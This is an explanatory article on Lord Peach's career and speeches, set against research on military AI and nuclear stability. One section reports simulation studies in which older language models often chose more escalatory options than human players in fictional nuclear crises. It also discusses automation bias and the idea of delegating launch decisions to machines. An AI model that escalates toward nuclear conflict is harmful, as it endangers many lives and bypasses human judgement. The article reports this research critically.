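# Stuart Peach on AI, New Military Technology and Strategic Stability

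## Peach's career and the ideas behind the debate

Stuart Peach, Lord Peach, is a retired Royal Air Force officer who headed the United Kingdom's armed forces as Chief of the Defence Staff from July 2016 to June 2018. He then chaired NATO's Military Committee, in which national defence chiefs advise the alliance, for three years, and he has sat in the House of Lords since 2022. In these posts he has spoken about drones, cyber operations, deterrence and, more briefly, artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers have argued at far greater length about whether military AI makes nuclear war more likely. Peach came to the subject through his service in nuclear strike squadrons, electronic warfare and intelligence.

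### From the cockpit to the intelligence staff

Peach trained as a navigator and began on the Canberra, a jet that took reconnaissance photographs, according to *Air Chief Marshal Lord Peach KG GBE KCB DL*, a biography from RUSI, the London defence think tank where he is a fellow. He then served three tours in Britain and Germany on the Tornado GR1, a strike aircraft. During these years he qualified as a nuclear, weapons and electronic warfare instructor. (Electronic warfare means using, jamming or deceiving radio, radar and navigation signals.) From 1994 to 1996 he commanded IX (Bomber) Squadron at RAF Brüggen in Germany and led the base's strike wing for NATO missions, both nuclear and conventional. This gave him responsibility for nuclear missions some twenty years before he became the government's chief military adviser.

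As the RAF's Director of Defence Studies from 1997, Peach commissioned research on air power and edited a collection of essays, *Perspectives on Air Power* (1998). He also took a Cambridge master's degree in international law and international relations. From 2000 to 2003 he ran the Air Warfare Centre at RAF Waddington and was also the UK's director of electronic warfare. He then moved to the Ministry of Defence to direct intelligence collection. In 2006 he became Chief of Defence Intelligence and deputy chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers.

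In March 2009 Peach became Chief of Joint Operations, commanding British forces in Afghanistan, Iraq and later Libya. He gave one of his fuller public accounts of how technology and judgement fit together at an October 2011 press briefing on the Libyan campaign, described in the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK forces' contribution to Libya campaign* (2011). He said that civilian casualties "would be a strategic liability for the campaign". He praised the weapons, especially Brimstone missiles, but he also attributed the precision of British strikes to how crews interpreted their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, and said that crews had held back several times. He conceded that the Tornado was an old aircraft but said that its software, intelligence and reconnaissance equipment were up to date. His remarks, which did not concern AI, show that he was enthusiastic about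 better information and weapons but still gave much of the credit to the people using them.

### Joint Forces Command

Peach next became the first head of Joint Forces Command, in December 2011. Lord Levene, a former head of defence procurement, had proposed the command in an independent review, published that June as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Reform* (2011). The army, navy and air force all depend on surveillance, target-finding, communications and information systems, which Levene described as the operational "glue" between them. Levene argued that no single service treated these systems as core to its own work, so they tended to lose out when the services set priorities. He also pointed to evidence of incoherent spending. His team counted around 80 organisations that could be called joint, and judged some of them to be in effect "orphaned".

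The remedy was a four-star commander, equal in rank to the heads of the three services, with a budget, a seat on the Chiefs of Staff Committee and a duty to argue for the shared capabilities when money was short. The new command would also lead the development of joint warfare, turning lessons from operations into advice on how the services should fight together. Levene expected the command to cost nothing extra.

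Levene's chapter on the command does not mention cyber, and the following chapter lists "some cyber operations" among the strategic business that should stay with the ministry's head office. General Sir David Richards, then Chief of the Defence Staff, linked cyber to the command in a June 2011 news story from the UK Ministry of Defence, saying he expected the command to help integrate the three services with "new capabilities such as cyber operations". By March 2012 the ministry's founding paper, *Joint Forces Command* (2012), had included cyber in Levene's "glue" alongside intelligence, training and medical services.

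Levene's reasoning readily applies to cyber. All three services send orders and intelligence over shared networks, so an intruder threatens all of them, but none has much reason to pay for the common defence. *National security summit*, a 2012 UK Ministry of Defence speech, added an operational reason. Military work can be a matter of life and death, and adversaries often try to counter it, so the command's job was to make sure planners took cyber into account from the start.

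On 2 April 2012 the command took over the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs overseas operations, along with the special forces directorate, the ministry's doctrine centre, Defence Intelligence and the Defence Cyber Operations Group. This went further than Levene, who had wanted intelligence analysis to stay in head office. The command had about 30,000 people, including forces on operations, under a headquarters of roughly 150 at Northwood, north of London. The Chief of Joint Operations and the Director Special Forces belonged to the command but answered directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff on operations, so Peach's task was mostly to prepare, fund and champion capabilities that others would use.

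Peach gave a private briefing in Washington in March 2012. The host, the Atlantic Council (2012), said he would be in charge of all the UK's military cyber capabilities and called him the broad equivalent of General Keith Alexander, the head of US Cyber Command. The comparison is generous, because Peach left a month before the formal start of the joint forces cyber group, which plans and directs the work of the cyber units. Parallel Parliament's record of the *Defence and Cyber-security Debate* (2014) dates that start to May 2013.

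Peach said little about cyber in his public statements as head of the command. The Atlantic Council's notice of the briefing does not quote him. He was not among the witnesses when the Commons Defence Committee took evidence on cyber-security on 16 May 2012. UK Parliament's *Defence and Cyber-security* (2012) lists them as a minister, an air commodore and the ministry's chief information officer. Peach's published remarks are about organisation. When he took up the post, he said the command's purpose was "to optimise the delivery of joint capabilities", which he said he had cared about throughout his career (UK Ministry of Defence, *First Commander of Joint Forces Command takes up post*). At the launch four months later, he promised "world-class support to our military forces" (UK Ministry of Defence, *New Joint Forces Command established*, 2012). These conventional remarks reveal little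 about how he thought a cyber attack might unfold or what Britain should do about one.

Peach made his clearest remark from this period on why information needs defending, though a brief one, in a July 2013 speech to an air power conference in London (Shephard Media, 2013). He was by then Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, a post he held until May 2016. The RAF was reviewing its command and control system because it feared that adversaries could exploit over-complicated procedures. Peach said the services had refined the use of force "to a fine art", but their freedom to use it "relies on the accurate flow of information". On this view, precise weapons are little use to a force whose information an enemy has corrupted or cut off.

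In June 2018 Peach gave his farewell speech as Chief of the Defence Staff at Policy Exchange, a London think tank. Dean Godson, who chaired the event, appears to credit him with having prompted the think tank's work on "lawfare" while at Joint Forces Command, though the transcript, Peach (2018), in *Valedictory Address as Chief of the Defence Staff*, is garbled at that point. Lawfare is roughly the use of law and litigation to constrain military operations. The work led to two publications, *The Fog of Law* and *Clearing the Fog of Law*. Asked what progress there had been, Peach did not claim credit. "I don't think we need to be too frightened of the law," he replied, pointing to well-rehearsed procedures, outside scrutiny and legal officers who support commanders on operations.

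Joint Forces Command later became UK Strategic Command, which lists leadership in "the cyber and electromagnetic domain" first among its responsibilities. Peach went on to become Chief of the Defence Staff. In December 2017 he opened the *Annual Chief of the Defence Staff Lecture 2017* with the standing tasks that get little publicity, including the continuous nuclear deterrent patrols at sea, then in their forty-seventh year.

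### Warning time and strategic stability

The wider debate centers on deterrence and strategic stability. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack by making the expected losses or chance of failure too high. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. A state can strengthen its deterrent and damage stability at the same time, for instance by building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Stability depends heavily on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and be used to retaliate, because a government that trusts them can wait before firing. If it thinks its missiles may soon be destroyed, it has a reason to launch them first.

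In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer make a careful case that AI could upset this balance. Neither their argument nor the reply to it comes from Peach. The paper is mostly about AI outside nuclear weapon systems. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that they will keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain, France and the United States did so jointly in 2022. These promises do not cover the conventional systems that shape what leaders believe is happening.

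The first step in the argument is that AI speeds up the detection of threats and the coordination of a response. If one side moves faster, the other feels that it must too, so leaders have fewer minutes to decide whether a warning is real. This time pressure is worst for Russia and the United States, which keep some forces ready to launch on warning of an attack, before any warhead lands. It is milder for a country such as India, which pledges not to use nuclear weapons first and typically stores its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race for advanced AI will speed up the automation of warfare, which raises the prospect of states handing launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

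Leaders who are short of time rely on machine output that they cannot check. Decision-support systems, the software that sorts intelligence for commanders, may describe a situation, predict what comes next or recommend an action. Chernavskikh and Palayer point out that even a system that only describes can steer its user towards an alarming interpretation through its layout and wording. Many modern systems are also opaque, so the user sees a conclusion without the reasons for it. Combined with automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without scrutiny, this opacity may leave the human in charge merely approving the system's output. Transparency would not fully solve the problem, because an officer who understands the software perfectly may still lack the time to test its answer.

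AI may be weakest at the task that matters most in a crisis, judging whether a rival is bluffing. This is much harder to calculate than where a ballistic missile will land, because physics governs the missile's flight. Chernavskikh and Palayer recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm, and doubt that AI could have shown the same scepticism.

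A conventional conflict can turn nuclear even if neither side wants it to, because conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either kind of missile. If one state uses AI to mount a cyber attack on a satellite, meaning only to hamper a conventional campaign, the victim may conclude that somebody is blinding its nuclear forces before a first strike, and respond accordingly. This is usually called inadvertent escalation, which happens when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to.

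Most of the evidence is reasoning about mechanisms, since nobody has observed a nuclear crisis involving these systems. The SIPRI paper cites a 2024 study of fictional crises in which older language models often chose more escalatory options than human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed newer models in simulated nuclear crises, found sophisticated reasoning, and noted that earlier writers had theorised without data on how AI makes decisions. Such simulations test what a model would do if it were in charge. They are less informative about the more likely arrangement, in which a hurried human reads a model's summary.

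Some evidence about that arrangement is reassuring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. It concludes that training can lower the risk. It also warns that reducing over-trust does not prevent algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because a machine gave it, and that senior commanders can create risks unrelated to an individual operator's bias. The conditions of an experiment at a military academy are also very different from those facing a head of government with minutes to decide.

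The counter-argument is that better information can steady a crisis. Leaders escalate partly because they are guessing. If AI helps analysts to recognise a false alarm, or to see that a rival's missile units have not left their bases, it removes a reason to attack. Faster assessments can also give leaders more time to think, provided that the other side's weapons have not sped up by as much. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists better strategic warning among AI's effects but also warns of new vulnerability and uncertainty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* grants that delegating to AI might make decisions more rational. But it also cites the war scholar Kenneth Payne on the Cuban missile crisis, in which a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

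The optimistic case is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a missile is in the air, and weakest on questions of intent. Another problem is that surveillance that reassures one side can expose the other, since a system that can confirm a rival's mobile launchers are idle in their garrisons also provides the locations needed to strike them. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced nuclear powers to remain survivable in the near term. They are more concerned about states with smaller and less varied arsenals, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea.

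## Speeches as Chief of the Defence Staff, 2016 to 2018

Peach gave his first annual lecture to RUSI as Chief of the Defence Staff in December 2016. According to Forces News' *Chief Of Defence Staff*, he said that Britain had entered a "strategic state-on-state era of competition" and should worry about how it responds to propaganda, cyber attacks and hybrid warfare, which mixes military pressure with disinformation and other means short of open war. He said the idea of defending the south coast in a re-run of 1940 no longer worked. A year later he spoke at RUSI again, listing more threats and proposing some remedies.

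### The RUSI lecture of December 2017

Peach opened with the submarines that keep British nuclear weapons permanently at sea. He thought North Korea's weapons made the submarines' importance obvious to the audience, so he did not argue for them. He also did not mention their stabilising role as second-strike weapons.

Most of what he said about deterrence concerned conventional forces deployed where Russia could see them. RAF Typhoons were meeting Russian long-range aircraft near British airspace, and a British armoured battlegroup was in Estonia. He wanted fresh thinking about training "in-sight of Russia to demonstrate modern deterrence". He also praised the Joint Expeditionary Force, the UK-led group of northern European countries that Sweden and Finland had joined that year. He argued that Russia was modernising its forces, learning from Ukraine and Syria, and growing more willing to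 take risks. He said modernised Russian land systems had destroyed two Ukrainian brigades in a few minutes, and that their operators were not necessarily regular troops.

Peach's warning about seabed cables made the news, though it took up only a few sentences of the speech. He called their vulnerability "a new risk to our way of life" and asked his listeners to imagine someone cutting them, which would "immediately and potentially catastrophically" affect the media and the economy. In response, he said, Britain should develop its maritime forces with its allies to "match and understand" the Russian fleet. According to a recent report for Policy Exchange, cited in the BBC's *Russia a 'risk' to undersea cables, defence chief warns*, there were an estimated 213 cable systems, and undersea cables carried about 97% of global communications and $10 trillion in financial transactions a day.

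Those totals show how much depends on the whole network, but not how much an attacker could stop by cutting a few cables. In July 2023, the Lords International Relations and Defence Committee put Peach's warning to Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at RUSI. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Kaushal called the risk real but pointed out that transatlantic traffic has many alternative routes, so an attacker would have to cut a lot of cables to have much effect. Few vessels can reach the depths where repair is hardest. Secure military cables are more exposed because there are so few of them. Kaushal recalled that in 2007 natural damage to a cable used by the US Department of Defense shut down all American drone flights over Iraq for an extended period. Lee Willett, an independent naval analyst, was more worried and called the threat "a clear and present danger", especially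 for an island.

Kaushal's evidence supports a narrower version of Peach's warning. Only a large attack would cause a national catastrophe, but a small one could disable a force that controls its drones through a long-distance link. This fits Peach's 2013 remark that the use of force depends on an accurate flow of information.

Peach then turned to "Anti-Access Area Denial", which he described as "integrated and lethal, layer-upon-layer air defences". An aircraft that escapes one layer meets the next, so the defender can keep an opponent out of a whole region. He concluded mainly that Britain needed to know how to move equipment through the Channel Tunnel and across Europe, or else discuss with its allies storing it there in advance. He added that he would be delighted to see the army's old railway squadron back in Germany. Later he listed the weapons already in and around Syria, including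 advanced surface-to-air missiles, electronic warfare and anti-ship missiles, and said that unmanned boats packed with explosives were "not a theory or movie story".

Peach used these threats to argue for innovation, which he thought the ministry too often turned into a process. He asked for "big bets on what might work", in upgrades as well as new equipment, and wanted results "in months and not years". To get them, he was willing to sometimes take more risk in test and evaluation, the trials equipment goes through before it enters service, and to rely more on demonstrations and experiments. Careful trials make it less likely that troops receive faulty equipment, but they take time, and Peach feared that an enemy who modernised faster would leave British forces "overmatched". He gave no rule for deciding which trials to shorten or when to give up on a failing bet.

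He also wanted equipment to be "much, much less bespoke". He said Britain had no monopoly on making the best equipment and should be wary of simply seeking higher specifications, because custom designs cost a lot. This is slightly at odds with making big bets, since a buyer who chooses existing products is usually trying to avoid a gamble. The two are most compatible if the bet is on adapting something that already works elsewhere.

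In cyber operations, Peach's remedy was to use reserves and contractors creatively to build "a true Total Force for cyber". By Total Force he meant regulars, reserves, civil servants and contractors treated as one force. He already had a working model in the sponsored reserves, company employees who drove the army's tank transporters or serviced RAF aircraft and deployed with the squadrons. A similar arrangement would give the forces access to computer specialists who did not want a full military career.

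### The passage on AI

Peach raised AI near the end, when he discussed affordability. The pound had fallen, complex equipment had become more expensive, and the forces had to pay their people properly, so he wanted efficiencies, less overlap between the services and more creative use of the Total Force. He also said the forces should accept some risk on new technology that was already "proven in industry". Britain was "not at the forefront" of adopting AI or "algorithmic warfare", he said, "but we need to be", because that was the way to become "not just more efficient but more effective".

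He said nothing else about AI in the lecture. "Algorithmic warfare" usually means the use of AI and data processing in military analysis, decisions and operations, but Peach did not define it or name a system or a task. His mention of efficiency fits his budget problem, since software might do the same work with fewer people. He presumably meant effectiveness against the Russian threat, which he had spent much of the evening describing, but he did not explain how AI would help.

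The only risk Peach raised in the passage was buying something that disappoints. He did not mention software making mistakes, human control of weapons, or machines speeding up a crisis. These two sentences about money do not show that the government ignored these questions. In his July 2018 *Speech delivered at the Air Power Conference*, Mark Lancaster, the armed forces minister, praised the lecture's candour about present threats and also addressed human control. He said it was easy to imagine taking people out of the cockpit, but "I cannot foresee a period when we'll take them out of the loop."

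Being "proven in industry" is also weaker evidence that AI will work in war than it seems. A program that spots faults in a factory has worked where nobody was trying to fool it, whereas a military opponent will jam its sensors and feed it false data. Peach had been the UK's director of electronic warfare and knew this kind of deception well. He never connected his call for AI with his call for more risk in trials, but a ministry that acted on both could field AI with less of the testing that shows whether an opponent can fool it.

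More than eight years later, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, who now holds Peach's old post, gave much the same diagnosis. In *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, delivered in June 2026, Knighton (2026) described several military uses of AI, including an army project in Estonia that helps soldiers make faster decisions, but said these uses "remain small scale and to some extent experimental". He made the military argument that Peach had left out, that AI can digest more information than any human headquarters and that the side that decides faster tends to win. He was also blunter than Peach about risk: "The greater the opportunity, the greater the risks we should be prepared to run." He said that humans, not machines, would remain accountable for decisions to use lethal force.

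Outside critics now raise the question of safeguards. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue for them in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, objects to secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The objection to contractors bears directly on Peach's advice, because he had told the forces to look to industry.

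Straight after discussing AI, Peach turned to history. He said the Battle of Cambrai, a British attack in France in late 1917 known for its massed tanks, was "very much about innovation on the battlefield" and had "a remarkable effect". He described air power as "flimsy" in 1914 but able to change outcomes by 1918. He also cited wartime medicine and the 1942 battle of El Alamein, and concluded that there was "nothing new in modernising the existing force structure".

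The general point is fair, since armies have adopted unfamiliar machines under pressure before and gained from it, but it gives less support to the call to adopt AI. Peach had introduced AI in the lecture as a way to save money, and none of his examples is about that. All of them come from wars already under way, in which the enemy soon shows whether an idea works. A peacetime force has to find out through trials, which Peach wanted to loosen. By his own account air power needed four years of war to mature, which is an argument for persistence at least as much as for delivery in months. He also chose only successes, so his list cannot show how often a big bet succeeds. Tanks changed what commanders could do, so Cambrai offers little guidance on how to check the beliefs a commander forms from intelligence sorted by software.

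### The Policy Exchange address of June 2018

Peach returned to several of these themes on 5 June 2018, six days before he handed over to General Sir Nick Carter. He told Policy Exchange that cyber attacks and disinformation were real, and that "subversion" was a better word for them than "hybrid". He concluded that "we need collective deterrence, as well as collective security". Collective security is NATO's promise that allies will defend each other. Peach did not define collective deterrence, but in context it seems to mean allies acting together to discourage hostile acts that fall short of invasion. Such acts are hard to deter when nobody is sure who is responsible, and Peach called working out "what is going on" a key challenge.

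Peach argued for missile defence by citing Yemen, where fighters outside any regular army had launched more than 100 ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia. As such weapons spread, he said, Britain had to be "very serious" about defending against them, in research as well as in future equipment. In theory, missile defence can weaken strategic stability, because a shield good enough to stop retaliation could make a first strike look safer. This is much less of a worry with a defence against a few missiles from a small force than with one built to stop a large nuclear arsenal. Peach did not say which kind he meant, though his example suggests the former.

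He was more specific about cyber specialists than he had been in December. "I am quite relaxed about having a cyber force who don't deploy overseas," he said, because their work was in Britain. The forces could therefore relax their medical standards for these recruits. When Larisa Brown of the *Daily Mail* asked him to expand, he said he meant only cyber and similar jobs: "it's the skills we're after". In his last interview in the post, Forces News' *Chief Of The Defence Staff On The Future Of UK Armed Forces*, he made reservist cyber units a priority and said Britain needed a cyber deterrent as well as a defence, but he did not explain how the deterrent would work.

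Peach mentioned AI in answer to a question, not in the address itself. Admiral West, who had also been Chief of Defence Intelligence, asked whether Britain was drawing on the Political Warfare Executive, which had run covert propaganda against the Axis powers. Peach turned from propaganda to intelligence in his answer. He wanted more use of "trusted and verified open sources", meaning publicly available information such as news reports, and admitted that this "doesn't come naturally" to intelligence staff. He called this "a classic area" where Britain could take greater advantage of AI and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules.

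Peach makes a better argument for AI here than in the RUSI lecture, because he identifies a specific task for it. Far more is published every day than analysts can read, and software can sort it quickly. Producing information that is "trusted and verified", as Peach put it, is harder. A program may find a thousand accounts of the same event without establishing that any of them is true, and a state running a disinformation campaign will plant material for it to find. Peach had complained about fake news earlier that morning but did not mention this problem. Such software could strengthen stability by helping leaders recognise a false alarm, or weaken it by giving them a confidently worded summary of a rival's propaganda.

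Peach also relied on personal contact. In both speeches he said that links between armed forces could be "load-bearing" in times of political turbulence, meaning that officers can keep working together when their governments are at odds. In 2018 the pressing case was Brexit. He told David Bond of the *Financial Times* that he had attended every meeting of defence chiefs at the EU's Military Committee since taking up his post, and that he wanted to "keep the door open" to cooperation. Three months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, Jonathan Beale of the BBC asked Peach whether the rhetoric against Russia made him uncomfortable. Peach quoted Churchill on talking being better than war and said that Britain should "study Russia as much as talk about Russia". He said that nothing barred him from meeting Russian officers in his next job at NATO, and that he looked forward to it. Such meetings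 can help officers judge a rival's intentions, the task machines do worst, but only if each side has some reason to believe the other.

The MP Philip Dunne asked whether Peach had done enough to get new equipment into service before it was out of date. Peach said the record was good in parts. He said the ministry now had better oversight of what it asked for, which would catch "some of the more outlandish requirements we used to set". He had told the new head of the procurement agency to work more with small companies, "even aggressively". He hoped the Modernising Defence Programme, the government's defence review at the time, would remove some of the checks the ministry had built up over the years. In his last answer, he was less patient, comparing the bureaucracy to a supertanker that was only now turning and saying, "we should be able to drag technology to the front line more quickly".

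Peach remained concerned about procurement after he joined the Lords, and it is still a problem. In October 2026, Mike Martin, a member of the Commons Defence Committee, was still criticising late and over-budget programmes in Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP*.

### Press and professional reactions

Peach's joke about the railway squadron proved wrong, as the headlines were about undersea cables. The *Financial Times* published *Undersea cables at risk of Russia attack, warns UK armed forces chief* (2017), and Reuters published *Britain Says West Must Defend Undersea Cables from Russian Navy* (2017). The *Independent* ran Singh's *Russia 'could cut UK's undersea internet cables', defence chief warns* (2017) the same night.

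Some of the coverage was more definite than the speech. The Financial Times quoted Peach as saying that disruption would do damage "immediately — and catastrophically", but RUSI's transcript and the BBC both quote him as saying "potentially catastrophically". The newspaper may have worked from a text released in advance. The BBC reported that NATO had made protecting the cables a priority. In the transcript, Peach said the allies had prioritised the "Sea Lines of Communication", which normally means shipping routes, and then raised the cables as a new risk.

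People later remembered the warning as newer than it was. Knighton (2025), in *Chief of the Defence Staff speech*, recalled the "splash" that Peach made when he spoke "for the first time about Russia's targeting of undersea cables". The warning was new in coming from the head of the armed forces, but Rishi Sunak, then a Conservative backbencher, had set out the danger in the Policy Exchange report earlier that month. Policy Exchange said that Peach had "echoed" its warnings.

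The Wavell Room, a British defence website whose team attended the lecture, gave military readers a fuller account in *RUSI Annual Chief of the Defence Staff Lecture 2017*. The article treats the cables as one part of a wider appeal for public recognition of what the forces do. The Wavell Room wonders whether the line "we do a lot for our country" was a veiled request for money, but notes that Peach then told the forces to do better with what they had. It adds that other service chiefs were also asking for more risk-taking, and suggests that the message could be aimed at politicians as well as commanders. Neither the Wavell Room nor the BBC mentions AI.

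Forces News' *Head Of The Armed Forces* covered the Policy Exchange address and led with Peach's remark that he was "deeply uncomfortable" about investigations of veterans who had served in Northern Ireland. Nobody in the audience asked about AI. James Kidner, who worked for a start-up that built large-scale simulations, asked how to recommend a military career to his children.

The sharpest exchange was about press access. Peach had said that the forces' standing tasks, such as the nuclear patrols, rarely reached the media. Deborah Haynes of *The Times* replied that the ministry did not let journalists in, and that she had been asking to visit the Trident submariners since 2010. She added that Peach had "not given a single newspaper interview about your strategic vision", and said all his predecessors had done so. Peach answered that he had held press conferences and gave an on-the-record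 lecture at RUSI every year, and that he had not meant to criticise the media. He did not dispute her point about newspapers. He gave his farewell interview to Forces News, which serves a military audience, and it covered pay, morale, Brexit, Russia and cyber reservists.

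## Chairing NATO's Military Committee, 2018 to 2021

Peach moved to Brussels in June 2018. The allied defence chiefs had elected him the previous September, making him the first Briton to chair the committee in 25 years, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Chief appointed as NATO Chairman of Military Committee* (2017). He became the alliance's most senior officer and the principal military adviser to its Secretary General, Jens Stoltenberg, but he commanded no forces. One supreme commander runs NATO's operations from Belgium, and another, in Norfolk, Virginia, works on how its forces should change.

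The committee turns decisions by the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments meet, into military strategy and advises the Council on what is feasible. Three months after Peach left, NATO (2021) said this advice was meant to ensure that political decisions are "militarily attainable". Peach gathered the chiefs' views at each meeting and passed them to Stoltenberg and the Council. Because he spoke for about thirty countries, his public statements in these years are weaker evidence of his own opinions than his earlier speeches in London.

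### The Defense Writers Group interview

The Defense Writers Group (2019), a forum for defence reporters, questioned Peach on 13 November 2019, when he was in Washington for a NATO industry conference. He made no opening statement, so the reporters chose the subjects, and he declined several of them. He said the fighting in eastern Ukraine was a matter for people who study tactics, and the delay in American military aid was a matter for Washington. He also said the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another, was not NATO's business, though he conceded it brought "a mutual benefit".

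A reporter from *Defense News* asked whether NATO and the United States had discussed basing new missiles in Europe. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, had collapsed that August. Peach blamed Russian violations for its end and said discussions continued "around a number of issues, not specifically an individual type of weapon". This could have meant yes, so the correspondent from TASS, the Russian state news agency, asked again. "There is no discussion on that subject," Peach replied. Missiles based in Europe could reach targets in Russia within minutes, so a vague answer to a Russian journalist might have caused alarm.

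Peach was guarded about Russia in general. When a *Business Insider* reporter recalled him naming Russia and terrorism as the top two threats to NATO, he said he had "not actually described Russia as a threat publicly". He may have avoided the word, but his 2017 RUSI lecture had left little doubt that he saw Russia as a threat. Ten months after the interview, he told the defence chiefs that Russia's behaviour and "willingness to use force constitute a threat" to the region.

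Peach said deterrence required NATO to have credible forces, and he called dialogue with Russia "the second part". He said more about the forces, describing naval patrols from the Baltic to the Black Sea and a new headquarters in Norfolk, whose main task would be getting reinforcements across the Atlantic. NATO also wanted 30 battalions, 30 air squadrons and 30 ships ready to move within 30 days. When Julian Barnes of *The New York Times* asked whether smaller allies such as Belgium could contribute, Peach praised the effort without saying who could. He then brought up ports and European railways unprompted, though he admitted the reporters were probably not "remotely interested". The "collective deterrence" he had called for in 2018 depended partly on moving forces by rail.

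Cyber defence came up mainly through a question about whether NATO would restrict Chinese equipment in 5G mobile networks. Peach said the allies held different views and had not reached a conclusion, and he did not mention China in his answer. His own priority was to protect the networks NATO owns. Asked how far these depend on civilian infrastructure, he said "ultimately" they do. Barnes also asked what help allies wanted against Russian information attacks. Peach answered with general remarks on resilience and moved on to logistics.

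Peach showed most interest in the difficulty of establishing facts in war, which nobody had raised directly. When a CNN reporter asked how war had changed since the Balkans, he talked about a "steady erosion of the rules of war" and violent images online. "The quest for truth on the battlefield becomes ever more elusive," he said, and he asked the reporters how they verified claims from new digital platforms. As Chief of the Defence Staff, he had felt the problem keenly when British troops were killed, because the chain of command had to inform the families properly. He said it was getting harder to work out what had happened fast enough to answer online claims. Peach was talking about the media and did not connect this to a possible missile attack, where a leader has much the same problem and far less time.

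The last question, from a *Defense Daily* reporter, was about how NATO might use AI in decision-making and coordination, and what ethical problems it would have to work through. Peach said the command in Norfolk was running workshops on AI and that there had been a recent away day in Belgium. He wanted small companies and universities involved as well as large contractors. He said NATO was "right on the edge" of making AI "for peaceful purposes in support of a defensive alliance" a reality. When the reporter pressed him for details, he said the aim was practical projects in command and control, resilience and logistics.

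This was more specific than his 2017 call for Britain to adopt AI, which had named no task. The three uses carry very different risks, since a program that misleads a headquarters about an enemy's movements could help start a war, while sending spare parts to the wrong depot causes a delay. Using AI in command and control is also awkward for an alliance. The Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies* argues that the speed of an AI-enabled conflict would leave allies less room to negotiate with one another. Peach discussed none of this, and on ethics he said only that NATO would use AI for "the right purposes". He gave no date and named no system, so it is hard to say whether "quite close" was right.

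### Space, hypersonic weapons and China

Peach did not mention AI in his *Opening remarks* (2020) to the defence chiefs on 18 September 2020, at a meeting the pandemic had moved from Rome to video. He covered two subjects missing from the Washington interview. The first was space, which NATO had declared an operational domain alongside land, sea, air and cyberspace. He warned that "satellites can be jammed, hacked or weaponised". He presented the danger broadly, as a threat to something people rely on every day, and did not single out the early-warning satellites that matter most to nuclear stability.

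The other was China, which he called "both a challenge and opportunity". He was much blunter in his last week as chairman, when he told the *Financial Times* that it was "quite shocking how quickly China has built ships". In the same interview, reposted as *Senior NATO Officer Says China's Rapid Military Evolution 'Shocking'* (2021), he pointed to Chinese spending on cyber and "other forms of information management, not least facial recognition". Facial recognition uses AI, but mostly for policing and surveillance, and he did not explain how it would help China in a war.

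In a statement after the September meeting, Peach said Russia had made hypersonic weapons operational (NATO, 2020). These fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, so defenders have less time to work out where they are heading. He said they were "clearly a concern for this committee" but promised that "we will not mirror Russia's actions". He had also endorsed arms control that morning. The promise was one of his clearest statements in favour of restraint, but it had limited force because the chair cannot bind any ally and the United States was already developing its own hypersonic weapons.

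Peach spoke about technology twice more in 2021, both times briefly. In January, in his *Opening Remarks* (2021) to the chiefs, he called innovation "an essential part of deterrence and defence" and said it needed investment. In May, in remarks published by NATO (2021), he listed "disruptive technologies" among the threats to the alliance, between cyber attacks and nuclear proliferation, and moments later said NATO was investing in them. The two statements are compatible, since NATO may need the same technologies to defend itself that Russia could use against it. But he did not consider whether the allies' investment might make Russia more nervous.

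### Contacts with General Gerasimov

Peach's most direct contribution to stability was to keep talking to General Valery Gerasimov, chief of Russia's General Staff. He inherited the channel from his predecessor, General Petr Pavel, who had spoken to Gerasimov by phone in March 2017 and arranged to meet him in Baku, Azerbaijan, that September, as NATO (2017) announced. Peach told the TASS correspondent in Washington that the dialogue was "not business as usual", because NATO did not recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea, but that it offered reassurance.

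Peach and Gerasimov spoke by phone in August 2019, met in Baku on 26 November and spoke again on 2 July 2020. NATO (2019) said that open channels helped to "reduce misunderstandings and increase predictability", and its readouts of the other two contacts are similarly general. The Russian side gave more detail. Gerasimov said that in Baku they discussed how to prevent incidents where Russian and NATO forces operate close together, and whether to resume talks between military experts (Kerimkhanov, AzerNews). The July call covered arms control and the prevention of incidents during military activity, according to TASS's *Russia's military chief discusses arms control with NATO Military Committee head*, while NATO (2020) named only COVID-19 as a topic.

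None of the NATO readouts mentions AI or uses the term "strategic stability". By contrast, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2019) listed strategic stability among the topics their chairman, General Mark Milley, discussed with Gerasimov in Bern that December. The difference makes sense, because Milley represented a government with a nuclear arsenal to negotiate over and Peach did not. Peach could, however, reduce the risk that a collision between aircraft, or an exercise that looked like an attack, would escalate because neither side called the other. In September 2019 he also told the defence chiefs that NATO should be open about its deployments and exercises, according to the US Department of Defense's *NATO Defense Chiefs Look to Build on 70 Years of Peace* (2019).

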